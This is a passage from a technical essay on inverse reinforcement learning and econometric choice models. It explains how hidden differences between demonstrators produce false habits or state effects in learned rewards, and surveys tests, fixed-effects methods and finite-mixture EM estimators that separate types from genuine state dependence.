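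A more restricted reward can rule out the false habit. Suppose the analyst lets the couriers' reward depend only on the bank where they work today. The model must then predict the same choice probabilities whether a courier worked on the left or right bank yesterday. Half of all choices are L, so the estimated preference between the banks is zero. The couriers appear indifferent, although each has a strong preference.

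This model fits the choices badly, which warns the analyst. It predicts that 50 per cent will choose L after either bank, but in the records 68 per cent do so after one bank and 32 per cent after the other. Checking only how often couriers work on each bank would miss the problem, because the share is 50 per cent in both the model and the records.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case in medicine. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else, but the records omit blood pressure. A conventional IRL method would assign B the higher reward and imply that a quarter of the doctors chose badly, because the recorded state doesn't distinguish the two groups of patients.

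If the record also included yesterday's treatment, the learned reward for repeating it would grow without limit, because patients whose blood pressure stayed low would receive A every day and those whose pressure stayed high would receive B every day. This would happen even though no doctor wanted to repeat a treatment for its own sake.

Some IRL methods, such as the adversarial IRL that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, make the reward depend only on the state, but for a different purpose. Rawat and Rust report that adversarial IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the true reward does not depend on the action. A state-only reward would rule out the couriers' false habit, because it could only assign a value to being on each bank.

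The same restriction does not prevent distortion in the analysis of unemployment, where the state includes elapsed time. Suppose the model assigns a reward only to being in each month of unemployment, with β = 0.9 and a value of zero after leaving. To fit the falling exit rates, the estimated rewards must rise from −0.47 in month 2 to −0.37 in month 3 and −0.26 in month 4, so unemployment appears less unpleasant each month. Each type's true reward is the same in every month.

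The false bonus, like any composition effect, requires sorting, so it could not arise among demonstrators who all drive the same fixed course. But sorting is hard to avoid when actions determine the next state.

The false bonus is small when people differ only slightly. It is 0.08 if the two types of courier choose L with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.52 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Penalising large or complicated rewards might shrink the false bonus, but it would also shrink the bonus for a genuine habit.

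### Acting on the learned reward

Suppose the firm replaces the couriers' own choices with a scheduling program that maximises the learned reward. That reward is 0.754 a day for staying and zero for crossing, so the program keeps every courier on the bank where he last worked. On any given day, a fifth of the couriers are on the bank they like less. If they chose for themselves, 80 per cent of them would work on their preferred bank the next day, but the program keeps them all on the other bank permanently, and each loses 1.39 a day.

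How much the learned reward misleads a planner depends on how people reached their current state. Suppose one schedule keeps each courier on his current bank and another assigns him a bank by coin toss every day. Under the learned reward, the first schedule is worth 0.377 more per day, whichever normalisation is used. Its true average advantage is 0.416 for couriers who chose their last location, because most of them are already where they want to be, and zero for couriers whom the firm had placed at random.

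The reward can therefore seem reliable while a planner leaves people in the states their own choices led them to, but fail once the planner starts moving them to other states.

Forecasts of how people respond to incentives are also wrong. If the firm adds 1 unit of reward to each day's work on the left bank, 92 per cent of the first type and 40 per cent of the second would work there, an average of 66 per cent. The model with the false bonus and β = 0 predicts 71 per cent on the first day and 79 per cent in the long run, because in that model each extra day on the left bank makes another more likely.

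The model also predicts that about 60 per cent would choose the left bank on the first day after the supplement ended, but the true figure would return to 50 per cent at once. A manager who relied on the model might pay for a temporary supplement, hoping to create a lasting habit.

The model in which reward depends only on today's bank is also wrong here. It predicts 73 per cent because it treats couriers with strong preferences as indifferent, and indifferent people respond more to a small incentive.

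Self-driving cars might learn a more dangerous error. Suppose hasty drivers ease off the accelerator 10 per cent of the time when the car ahead is at a comfortable distance and 30 per cent when it is close. For cautious drivers, the figures are 50 and 90 per cent. Cautious drivers rarely get close to the car ahead, so hasty drivers supply 90 per cent of the records at close range but only 30 per cent at a comfortable distance.

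In the pooled records, drivers ease off 38 per cent of the time at a comfortable distance and 36 per cent when close. A car that followed the learned reward would therefore ease off slightly less often when close, although every driver in the data eased off more often when close. The car could also be close to the vehicle ahead more often than a cautious driver would be, for instance when someone cut in front of it. These figures are invented, and a real system would have other safeguards, but the calculation uses only the pooled policy.

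### What experiments have tested

The closest experiment is in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024). They simulated three groups of experts who all crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right but preferred different paths. The groups supplied unequal numbers of demonstrations, listed as 40, 10 and 1 in the paper's text but 400, 25 and 3 in a caption.

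Standard maximum entropy IRL, applied to the pooled demonstrations, overfitted the paths in the data and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. Adding a penalty that favoured reward features the groups agreed on gave a better result, judging by pictures of the learned rewards. Ovinnikov and colleagues attributed the failure to a link between the experts' preferences and the states they visited, an explanation close to the sorting argument.

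However, the experiment does not isolate the error, because the researchers did not test whether the learned reward made behaviour seem to depend on the state when no individual's behaviour did. Their remedy also assumes that all the experts share an underlying goal, such as reaching the far corner, but the two types of courier have opposite preferences and share no such goal.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested their method on simulated walking robots, but created variety by adding random noise to the expert's actions on about 30 per cent of steps. Noise that changes from step to step resembles taste shocks more than lasting differences between demonstrators, so the poor transfer of the unpenalised rewards in these tests is little evidence about such differences.

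Researchers seldom compare a learned reward with the true one. They usually measure how well an agent performs after training on the learned reward, and the agent can perform well even if that reward wrongly attributes a habit to the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) presents a method for demonstrators of varying quality, but examines the recovered reward only in grid worlds, because rewards are hard to interpret in complex environments.

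A related error does appear in experiments on imitation learning, in which a program copies behaviour without inferring a reward. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) used a game with five levers, one of which was correct throughout each episode. The expert knew the correct lever and usually pulled it. The program learned from records of the expert's pulls and the noisy feedback on each one.

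In the records, the expert's last pull is good evidence of the next one, because both reflect the same hidden fact. One group of methods learned this link from the records alone. In some versions of the game, a program trained this way pulled a random lever first and then repeated it indefinitely, despite feedback that it was wrong, because it treated its own first pull as if the expert had made it. After 2,000 pulls, it was still right only one time in five.

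A hidden fact that stays fixed for an episode plays the same role as a type, and the program's repetition resembles the false bonus for staying put. Swamy and colleagues also cite several earlier reports of programs that learned to drive from demonstrations and repeated their previous steering, braking or acceleration. The parallel is limited, though, because the programs copied actions and the hidden fact concerned the task, not the expert's tastes.

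Methods that trained in the environment and compared whole histories with the expert's matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative. This fits the theorem on visit frequencies, since sequences can reveal differences that are lost in counts of state-action pairs. The later paper *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the analysis to hidden facts that change during an episode, which would include drifting tastes.

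Route choice would be a natural place to look for the error in real data. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed research on route choice up to August 2026. They note that lasting differences between travellers link each traveller's choices across repeated trips, and that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of selection. They also warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict how travellers respond to a toll or a road closure. Testing whether a method recovers preferences requires an actual intervention or simulated travellers with known preferences, and they found little evidence from interventions.

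Some results cited by Rawat and Rust suggest that learned rewards can work well in practice. In a 2024 study by Zhuang and colleagues, a reward learned by IRL guided simulated vehicles well in driving scenarios absent from the training data. In a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, a model that used adversarial IRL correctly predicted how a group of online fiction readers would respond in a field experiment. That model allowed for unobserved differences between readers, so its success does not show that a single pooled reward would have done as well.

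The best evidence on real people therefore comes from econometrics, but it also applies to IRL. When the discount factor β is zero, the model reduces to a logit. An IRL method applied to the soft drink purchases that Dano and colleagues studied, with the same variables, would therefore have returned their pooled coefficients as rewards for repeating a purchase. For cola, that reward would be more than ten times the estimate that accounts for each household's tastes. The size of the error is still unknown for problems with longer horizons or with neural networks as reward functions.

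## What data can separate types from state effects

Suppose the couriers described earlier all work for one firm. Half of them choose the left bank (L) over the right bank (R) with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. At a second firm, the couriers are all alike and have a real habit of returning to yesterday's bank, which each does 68 per cent of the time. At both firms, an analyst who counts how often each choice follows each state finds L after L in 34 per cent of the records, R after R in 34 per cent, L after R in 16 per cent, and R after L in 16 per cent.

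More records would only make these four numbers more precise. A pooled logit and the basic IRL methods use only these numbers, so they estimate the same bonus of 0.754 for staying put at both firms, although only the second firm's couriers have such a preference. To tell the firms apart, the analyst needs information beyond the counts, and each kind of extra information helps only under an assumption about people.

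### The order of one person's choices

Knowing which courier made which choice does not help if the records cover only two choices each. Let p be a courier's own chance of choosing L and D his recorded choice, 1 for L and 0 for R. If his earlier choices have no effect, the variation in choices has two parts, as de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, point out:

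$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within a person}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{between people}}$$

The covariance between a person's choices on two days gives the second part. At the first firm it is 36 per cent of the total, which is the correct share for lasting differences between couriers. The same calculation also gives 36 per cent at the second firm, even though the couriers there are identical. De Paula and Tamer warn that their method would count any real effect of past choices as a lasting difference between people.

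A third day separates the firms.

| Three-day record | First firm: two types, no habit | Second firm: one type, real habit |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| LRL | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| RLL | 0.080 | 0.109 |

At the first firm, a courier who favours the left bank produces any given record of two Ls and one R with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, whatever the order, because he ignores yesterday's choice. For the other type the probability is 0.032, and the average of the two is 0.080. At the second firm, LRL is less than half as likely as either of the other two records, because it needs two crossings and they need only one. With 1,000 couriers, the analyst would expect 80 of each record at the first firm, give or take about 9, and 51 LRL records at the second. With 100 couriers, chance could easily hide the difference.

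If types are fixed and past choices have no effect, swapping two days with the same recorded circumstances does not change the probability of a person's record. The analyst of Ana's commute could swap a dry Monday with a dry Thursday, but not with a wet one. An IRL analyst who has kept whole demonstrations can check whether this holds before fitting any reward.

If the records fail the test, something other than fixed types is at work, but the test does not identify it. De Paula and Tamer list three candidates: state dependence, random influences that carry over from one period to the next, and types that change. With the drifting tastes described earlier, a person's chance of choosing A is either 0.8 or 0.2, and each period there is a 10 per cent probability that it switches to the other value. In this example, the three sequences have probabilities of 0.096, 0.082 and 0.096, which is a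 weaker version of the second firm's pattern even though nobody has a habit.

Passing the test does not rule out state dependence either. When each draw from the urn adds another ball of the same colour, every order of two reds and one black has a probability of 1/12, yet each draw changes the chances for the next. The test also assumes that a type's chances are the same every day. Without that assumption, the order of choices is uninformative, because, as De Paula and Tamer note, any records of finite length fit a population in which each person's whole sequence of choices was settled in advance.

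### Constants that cancel

The order test can reveal that something is wrong with a model of fixed types, but it does not measure a habit. An analyst willing to assume a logit with fixed types can measure it without knowing anything about the types. Let y be 1 when a courier works on the left bank and 0 otherwise, and let α be his personal constant:

$$P(y_t=1\mid y_{t-1},\alpha)=\frac{e^{\gamma y_{t-1}+\alpha}}{1+e^{\gamma y_{t-1}+\alpha}}$$

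The analyst wants γ, the effect of yesterday's choice. She compares two four-day records that begin and end in the same way but have the middle choices reversed. Given the first choice y₀, the probabilities of the records (y₀, 1, 0, y₃) and (y₀, 0, 1, y₃) are, in that order:

$$\frac{e^{\gamma y_0+\alpha}}{1+e^{\gamma y_0+\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma+\alpha}}\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha y_3}}{1+e^{\alpha}}
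\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma y_0+\alpha}}\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha}}{1+e^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{e^{(\gamma+\alpha)y_3}}{1+e^{\gamma+\alpha}}$$

The same three denominators appear in both, in a different order. Both numerators contain α the same number of times, 1 + y₃. Dividing the first probability by the second therefore leaves

$$e^{\gamma(y_0-y_3)}$$

whatever the courier's constant. The chance of starting with y₀ is also the same for both records, so it cancels too, and the analyst needs no model of how each type reached its first recorded state.

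*Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Shin, 2026) gives a factorisation that explains why this works. The constant affects a record's probability only through the number of 1s and the number of days that follow each kind of choice. Two records with the same counts can differ only in how often a 1 follows a 1, which γ governs.

For the couriers, γ can be estimated by comparing the probabilities of the records LLRR and LRLR, since the ratio of the first to the second is e^γ. At the first firm both records have a probability of 0.026, so the ratio is 1 and γ is 0. At the second firm the probabilities are 0.074 and 0.016, a ratio of 4.5, so γ is 1.51. The pooled logit coefficient is 1.51 at both firms. The soft drink estimates use the same idea, and they fell to a small fraction of their pooled values once household tastes cancelled out.

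The method discards most of the data because it uses only couriers who change banks between the second and third days and end on the opposite bank from the one where they began. About 10 per cent of the couriers at the first firm meet both conditions. With records of 1,000 couriers, the estimate of γ would have a standard error of about 0.2.

The method also assumes that the shocks are independent from day to day. With the drifting tastes above, LLRR is about 1.47 times as common as LRLR, so the analyst would estimate γ as 0.38 when it is really zero. A logit fitted to such a person's own long record would be much further off, with an estimate of 1.19.

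### Covariates, planning and the size of the effect

Choices usually depend on other recorded variables too, such as weather or price. Honoré and Kyriazidou, in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, extended the cancelling argument to this case. If x is such a variable and κ its coefficient, the ratio becomes

$$e^{\kappa(x_1-x_2)+\gamma(y_0-y_3)}\qquad\text{provided that } x_2=x_3$$

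The denominators match only if x is the same on the last two days, because reversing the two middle choices changes which day's x appears alongside γ in them.

Exact matches are rare for a variable such as price. Honoré and Kyriazidou therefore give more weight to people whose values nearly match, and their estimates gain precision more slowly than usual as the sample grows. Their method cannot include a separate effect for each calendar period, because a variable marking the period never takes the same value twice. It also requires at least four observations per person, since Chamberlain had shown that three are not enough. They call the assumption of independent shocks a weakness of their method and earlier ones.

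The problem is harder when the recorded variable responds to past choices. For example, a shop may send discounts to customers who have stopped buying, so a customer's price today depends on whether she bought last month. Shin studies variables that take a limited number of values and depend on their own last value and the person's last choice. This dependence may differ from person to person. Shin proves that the cancelling method then cannot recover the coefficients, however many periods the analyst observes. Other methods also fail unless the analyst restricts how the variable responds to choices or how people's records begin.

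Planning ahead creates another difficulty, because a person's type then affects the value they place on the future as well as their current reward. The difficulty does not arise if the state is only yesterday's choice, because the value a courier places on the future becomes part of his constant and cancels with it.

If the state also includes how long he has worked on one bank, the value of continuing changes with the length of the run by an amount that differs between types, so no single constant can absorb it. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) accordingly finds that analysts can recover some parameters if people are myopic but not if they look ahead. Analysts can still recover a parameter if they find a pair of matched histories for it. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022)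 finds such pairs for several parameters of consumer demand, including switching costs. Each of these parameters equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two histories' probabilities.

How much yesterday's choice changes behaviour depends on a person's constant as well as on γ. With γ = 1.51, choosing L yesterday raises the chance of choosing it today from 50 to 82 per cent for a person whose constant is 0, but from 2 to 8 per cent for someone whose constant is −4. Because the cancelling method never estimates the constants, economists commonly thought that it could not give the average effect.

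Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that four periods are enough. In the simplest model the algebra is short. For any constant, the effect on a person's chance of choosing 1 equals (e^γ − 1) times her chance of moving from 0 to 1 times her chance of moving from 1 to 0. Anyone who starts at 0 makes those two moves by choosing 0, 1, 0, and anyone who starts at 1 makes them by choosing 1, 0, 1. The average effect over the whole population is therefore

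$$(e^{\gamma}-1)\,[P(0,1,0)+P(1,0,1)]$$

The term in brackets is the share of people who switch and then immediately switch back. At the second firm this share is 0.102, and multiplying it by 3.52 gives 0.36, which is the true gap between 68 and 32 per cent. At the first firm γ is zero, so the average effect is also zero.

### Exit rates and recorded differences

Comparing records that contain the same choices in a different order is impossible with a single spell of unemployment, because the record ends when the person finds a job. Spell lengths alone cannot separate types from duration dependence either, since different combinations of the two fit the same data. Data on people's characteristics can make it possible to separate them.

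In the proportional hazard model, the exit rate at time t of a person with recorded characteristics x and type v is

$$h(t\mid x,v)=\lambda(t)\,\varphi(x)\,v$$

Here λ(t) is the duration dependence that everyone shares. Elbers and Ridder showed in 1982 that, under certain conditions, the lengths of single spells can determine λ, φ and the distribution of types. *Nonparametric Identification in Nonseparable Duration Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Bonev, 2025) sets out conditions of this kind. φ must take at least two values, type must be unrelated to x, and the average of v must be finite. The analyst must also fix the scales, because doubling every v and halving λ gives the same distribution of spell lengths.

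To see why this works, suppose that a voucher doubles every job seeker's exit rate and that officials hand it out at random. The first group in the table has the fast and slow leavers used earlier, with constant exit rates of 0.5 and 0.1 a month. The second group consists of identical workers whose individual exit rates fall over time, so that without the voucher the two groups always have the same overall exit rate.

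| Month | Exit rate without voucher, either group | With voucher, two types | With voucher, identical workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.334 | 0.448 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.334 |
| 8 | 0.116 | 0.201 | 0.231 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

If workers are identical, the voucher always doubles the exit rate. If there are two types, fast leavers with vouchers exit sooner, so slow leavers make up a larger share of the remaining voucher holders. By month 4 the voucher holders' exit rate is only 1.4 times that of the others. The ratio returns to 2 once almost everyone remaining is a slow leaver. We can infer how much the types differ from how the ratio falls and recovers.

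The inference fails if the voucher's effect simply wears off, since that would also narrow the gap. Bonev regards the proportional form as hard to justify, because it follows from theories of job search only if workers are myopic and the analyst makes very specific assumptions about functional forms. The Austrian records, in which some workers left faster early in a spell and more slowly later, also conflict with the proportional form. Type is also probably related to many recorded characteristics, such as schooling. Bonev, citing Ridder, notes that the analyst can no longer separate types from duration dependence if the average of v may be infinite.

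Circumstances that change during a spell also provide evidence. Suppose that two regions have the same hiring conditions today, but one had a boom last spring. More of the fast leavers there found jobs during the boom, so the people still looking now leave unemployment more slowly. If past conditions affect today's exit rate only through who remains, the difference in exit rates between the regions measures sorting. This does not require a finite average, but it does require that job seekers did not foresee the boom and adjust their search beforehand.

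When people have more than one spell, the analyst can drop several of these assumptions. Bonev proves that two spells per person are enough to separate types from state effects if a person's type enters both exit rates in the same way, even if the length of the first spell affects the second. This partly answers the objection that long first spells might have damaged the Austrian workers' skills, but the damage must still multiply a worker's exit rate by a factor that depends only on the first spell's length and his recorded characteristics. Bonev does not offer a method of estimation.

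### When a person's own average misleads

Many recent studies track job seekers' applications and interviews month by month. Researchers often give each person a separate constant, called a fixed effect, so that the regression compares that person's monthly outcomes with their own average. This seems to remove sorting, because a person's type is the same in every month.

*Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (Zuchuat, 2025) shows that the estimates can be badly wrong if the outcome is linked to leaving the sample. The clearest case is an outcome that equals 1 in the month a person finds work and 0 before that. Someone who leaves in the third month has the record 0, 0, 1, and someone who never leaves has only zeros. Every individual record therefore rises with time or stays flat, so the regression will always estimate that the chance of leaving increases, even if it is actually constant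 or falling.

A fixed-effects regression on the 2,000 fast and slow leavers, followed for four months, estimates that each month raises a person's chance of finding work by 12 percentage points, even though nobody's chance changes. The raw exit rate falls from 0.30 to 0.16, which wrongly suggests that each person's chance declines.

Zuchuat simulated 1,000 people whose exit rates rose, stayed constant or fell, and the fixed-effects estimates showed rising rates in all three cases. In another set of simulations, 500 job seekers sent applications, received callbacks for interviews and left when an interview led to an offer. Fixed effects recovered the effect of time on the number of applications, because applications had little to do with leaving, but the estimates for callbacks were badly biased upwards.

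A regression that included each person's type came close to the truth, but researchers cannot observe type in real data. The evidence comes only from simulations, so the size of the bias in published studies is uncertain. The same problem could arise in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when demonstrations end once the demonstrator reaches a goal.

### Résumés with an assigned gap

A researcher who can assign the state avoids many of these assumptions. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent fictitious résumés to real job postings in 100 American cities and varied how long the applicants had been unemployed. The sample was 12,054 résumés and 3,040 job openings, according to *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The long-term unemployed usually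 include a larger share of people who tend to leave unemployment slowly, but in this experiment the length of the gap was unrelated to anything else about the applicant. Any difference in callbacks must therefore come from how employers treat the gap.

Callbacks fell significantly as the gap grew, and most of the fall came in the first eight months. This is true negative duration dependence.

The fall was also steeper where the local labour market was tighter. Kroft and colleagues consider this consistent with employers using the gap to screen applicants. An employer may reason that someone still out of work when jobs are plentiful is probably a weak candidate. If so, employers' suspicion comes from sorting among real job seekers, and it lowers the chances of a good worker who has merely been unlucky. Differences between people would then create a true effect of the state on individuals.

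Later experiments give mixed results on how general the penalty is. Bonev reports that Eriksson and Rooth (2014) found large drops in callbacks for low- and medium-skilled jobs but little or no drop for highly skilled ones. Farber and colleagues (2016) found that a long employment history could reduce or remove the penalty. The effect of a long gap therefore seems to depend on the job and the applicant, which is further evidence against a model that assumes the same duration dependence for everyone.

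The experiments cover only the employer's first decision. Fictitious applicants cannot lose skills, become discouraged or lower the wage they will accept, so finding no penalty would not show that real people's exit rates stay constant.

### Random starts for demonstrators

The same approach could work for reward learning, though the support for this is a derivation, not an experiment. Suppose each firm, without warning, moves every bicycle overnight to a bank chosen by coin toss. The next morning both banks have the same mix of types. At the first firm, 50 per cent of the couriers on each bank choose L, so the learned bonus for staying is zero. At the second firm, 68 per cent stay, so the bonus is still 0.754.

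Random placement helps only with the first choice after it. By the next morning, each bicycle is where its owner chose to leave it, and 68 per cent of the couriers at the first firm stay put. Fitting a reward to whole ten-day demonstrations that begin in random states lowers the false bonus only from 0.754 to about 0.67. The analyst needs to use the first choice after each random placement, or to place people at random repeatedly.

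If the firm moved the bicycles every night and the couriers knew it, today's choice would no longer affect tomorrow's state, and couriers who plan ahead might choose differently. The analyst would then have to use the new transition rule to infer the reward.

Repeated placement can also show whether everyone responds alike. De Paula and Tamer prove that if states are unrelated to type, a few choices per person are enough to estimate the average response to a change of state, the average of its square, and so on. Suppose that moving to the village made half the drivers 60 percentage points more likely to take the back road and the other half 40 points less likely. The average response would be 0.10, but the average square would be 0.26. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it, so the average square can exceed the average only if moving makes some drivers less likely to take the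 back road.

Random starts remove the false habit, but the learned reward still does not match any individual's reward. The first firm's couriers would appear indifferent between the banks, as they did when the reward could depend only on today's bank.

### Several environments, one reward

Varied data also helps IRL researchers, because a change in the transition rule narrows down the rewards that fit the same choices. Cao and co-authors showed in 2021 that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. Their result assumes that both sets of demonstrations reflect one reward, so if the demonstrators are of different types, the method can produce a reward that none of them has.

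Take the first firm again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The analyst has records from normal operation and from a period in which the firm returned every bicycle to the right bank each night. In the second period, 50 per cent of the couriers worked on the left bank each day. Only one reward fits both sets of records, apart from adding the same number to every entry:

| | Works on left bank | Works on right bank |
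|---|---|---|
| Bicycle on left bank | −0.08 | −1.59 |
| Bicycle on right bank | 0 | 0 |

This reward implies that couriers dislike crossing from left to right but not from right to left, though no courier has such a preference. The fit is exact in both environments, so the analyst has no reason to doubt the result.

A third environment would reveal the error. If the firm left every bicycle on the left bank each night, the learned reward would predict that 82 per cent of couriers would work there, but the true figure would still be 50 per cent. No single reward could fit all three sets of records. An analyst with data from more environments than are needed to determine the reward can therefore test whether one reward is enough. As with the order of choices, a failed test would not identify the cause, because the couriers' tastes might have changed between periods or different couriers might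 have worked in each.

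## Estimators that allow for types, and where they fail

When no single reward fits all the records, an analyst can fit a finite mixture, in which each person belongs to one of a few types and each type has its own reward. The analyst estimates the rewards and each type's share of the population together. Because no one's type is observed, the likelihood must average over the possible types. The false state effect disappears only if the analyst averages the likelihood of each person's whole sequence of choices, rather than averaging separately for each choice.

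### One type for a whole history

Let μ_k be type k's share of the population and π_k its policy. For a person who makes choices a_t in states s_t, the analyst could average over types in two ways:

$$\prod_t\sum_k\mu_k\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_k\mu_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The left-hand formula treats a person as if he drew a new type before every choice. At the first courier firm, where nobody has a habit, it therefore predicts that half the couriers choose the left bank each morning, wherever they worked the day before. The pooled shares choosing the left bank are actually 68 per cent after a day on the left and 32 per cent after a day on the right, so the formula can fit them only by adding a bonus for staying put. With the true preferences, that bonus must be 1.13, larger than the 0.754 estimated with a single reward.

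In the right-hand formula, each courier keeps one type throughout, so a long run on one bank is evidence of his type and can be explained without a bonus. For ten-day records from the first firm, a model with two types and no bonus makes a typical courier's record about twice as likely as a model with a single reward and a bonus does. For 100 couriers, it makes the combined records about 10³⁰ times as likely.

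If the analyst includes both types and a bonus, the estimated bonus falls to zero at the first firm but stays at 0.754 at the second, where the habit is real. The analyst must know which records belong to the same person, because the product runs over that person's choices.

### The estimation loop

The standard way to maximise this likelihood is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The analyst guesses each type's policy and share, then repeats a few steps until the estimates stop changing. She starts by calculating the probability that person i belongs to type k, given everything he did:

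$$q_{ik}=\frac{\mu_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\sum_j\mu_j\prod_t\pi_j(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

The average of q_ik over all people becomes the new share μ_k. She then counts choices as she would for a pooled policy, except that each person's records count towards type k with weight q_ik:

$$\hat\pi_k(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,N_i(s,a)}{\sum_i q_{ik}\,N_i(s)}$$

Here N_i(s, a) is the number of times person i took action a in state s, and N_i(s) is the number of times he was in that state. Finally, she fits a reward for each type with the same weights. Any IRL method that maximises a likelihood can do this, because it only needs to accept weighted records.

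Suppose the analyst of the first firm has ten-day records and first guesses that type 1 chooses the left bank 60 per cent of the time and type 2 chooses it 40 per cent of the time. A courier who chose the left bank on seven of the ten days then belongs to type 1 with probability 0.84. Once the estimates reach the true values of 80 and 20 per cent, this probability rises to 0.996.

| | Chose left after a day on the left | Chose left after a day on the right |
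|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 68% | 32% |
| Type 1 after one pass | 79% | 66% |
| Type 1 at the end | 80% | 80% |

One pass removes more than half of the false habit, measured in log odds, and later passes remove the rest.

The result can depend on the starting guess. If the analyst gives both types the same policy, every courier's type probabilities equal the population shares, and each pass returns the pooled estimate. A pass never lowers the likelihood, but the loop can still stop at a solution that is only locally best, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

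### Planning ahead with hidden types

If people plan ahead, the last step is expensive, because the analyst must solve a Bellman equation for every type on every pass. Arcidiacono and Miller often avoid this by using the choice probabilities in place of the solution. With σ = 1, the softmax rule implies V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) for any action a. One of their examples is a manager who decides each period whether to keep a bus engine or replace it. Replacement returns the mileage to zero, so the value of everything that follows it does not depend on the old mileage. When the analyst compares keeping with replacing, this value cancels, and for type k the difference is

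$$Q_k(s,\text{keep})-Q_k(s,\text{replace})=r_k(s,\text{keep})-r_k(s,\text{replace})-\beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,\text{keep})-p(s'\mid s,\text{replace})\big]\log\pi_k(\text{replace}\mid s')$$

Computing the sum requires only type k's chance of replacing the engine next period, which the weighted counts provide. Using a chance pooled across types would mix the types again.

A constructed example shows how much omitting the types can matter. Half the buses in a fleet are sturdy and half are fragile, and managers ignore the future when deciding whether to replace an engine. The chance of replacing a new engine is 5 per cent for a sturdy bus and 27 per cent for a fragile one, and wear raises the log odds of replacement by 0.3 per period for both.

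| Periods since the engine was new | Share of remaining buses that are sturdy | Chance of replacement, all buses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 57% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 74% | 20.5% |

Over three periods, the pooled log odds rise by 0.32, while each bus's own log odds rise by 0.9. An analyst who ignored the types would estimate the cost of wear at about a third of its true size. Fragile buses leave the high-mileage states early, and this sorting hides part of the effect of mileage.

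The same sorting affects records that begin late. In the supplement to Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), the simulated buses start at zero mileage and run for 30 periods, but the analyst sees only the last 20. A bus with high mileage in its first recorded period is therefore more likely to be sturdy. Arcidiacono and Miller let the initial probability of each type depend on that mileage and on a recorded characteristic of the bus, and they update this relationship on every pass of the loop. This adapts Wooldridge's approach to initial conditions.

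In an earlier version of the work, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2007) simulated teenagers' decisions about school and drugs. Their estimates were close to those from solving the full model and nearly as precise. In *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, Bruneel-Zupanc (2025) extends the approach to cases where people choose an action and an amount at the same time.

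Work in 2026 has concentrated on speed. In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) stop the inner solver after a few steps on each pass instead of running it to convergence. They prove that, for rewards that are linear in their parameters, two common versions of the method still give exactly the same estimates. In simulations, stopping early cut running time by up to 26 per cent for a single decision maker and up to 58 per cent for one estimator of games between firms. It does not reduce the false state effect.

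Chen and colleagues also applied their method to household cola purchases, allowing up to ten types in each of three income groups. Estimating a ten-type model took about five minutes on average. Ignoring the types understated how strongly households respond to price by up to about 85 per cent, and understated the cost of a soda tax to consumers by up to about 90 per cent. In the soft drink study by Dano and colleagues, allowing for types hardly changed the price coefficient. The two results are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues measure a response that depends on which households are close to switching, and their model also includes planning. Still, an analyst can't assume that ignoring types biases only the estimate of habit.

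### How long the histories must be

Two choices per person cannot reveal types. Three choices can do so in the courier example, if nobody has a habit. The unknowns are the left-bank probabilities of the two types, p₁ and p₂, and the share of type 1. The records give the chance of L on one day (0.5), on two days running (0.34) and on three days running (0.26). These are the population averages of p, p² and p³. Any p that takes only two values satisfies p² = cp − d, where c = p₁ + p₂ and d = p₁p₂. Averaging this equation, and then the same equation multiplied by p, gives

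$$0.34=0.5\,c-d,\qquad 0.26=0.34\,c-0.5\,d$$

The solution is c = 1 and d = 0.16, so the two probabilities must be 0.8 and 0.2.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove a more general identification result. In a simple case where all types face the same transitions, three periods are enough if the recorded circumstances take at least as many values as there are types, and if changes in those circumstances shift the types' choices in sufficiently different ways. If the previous choice also matters, about six periods can be enough, provided that each type's rule stays the same over time and depends only on the latest state.

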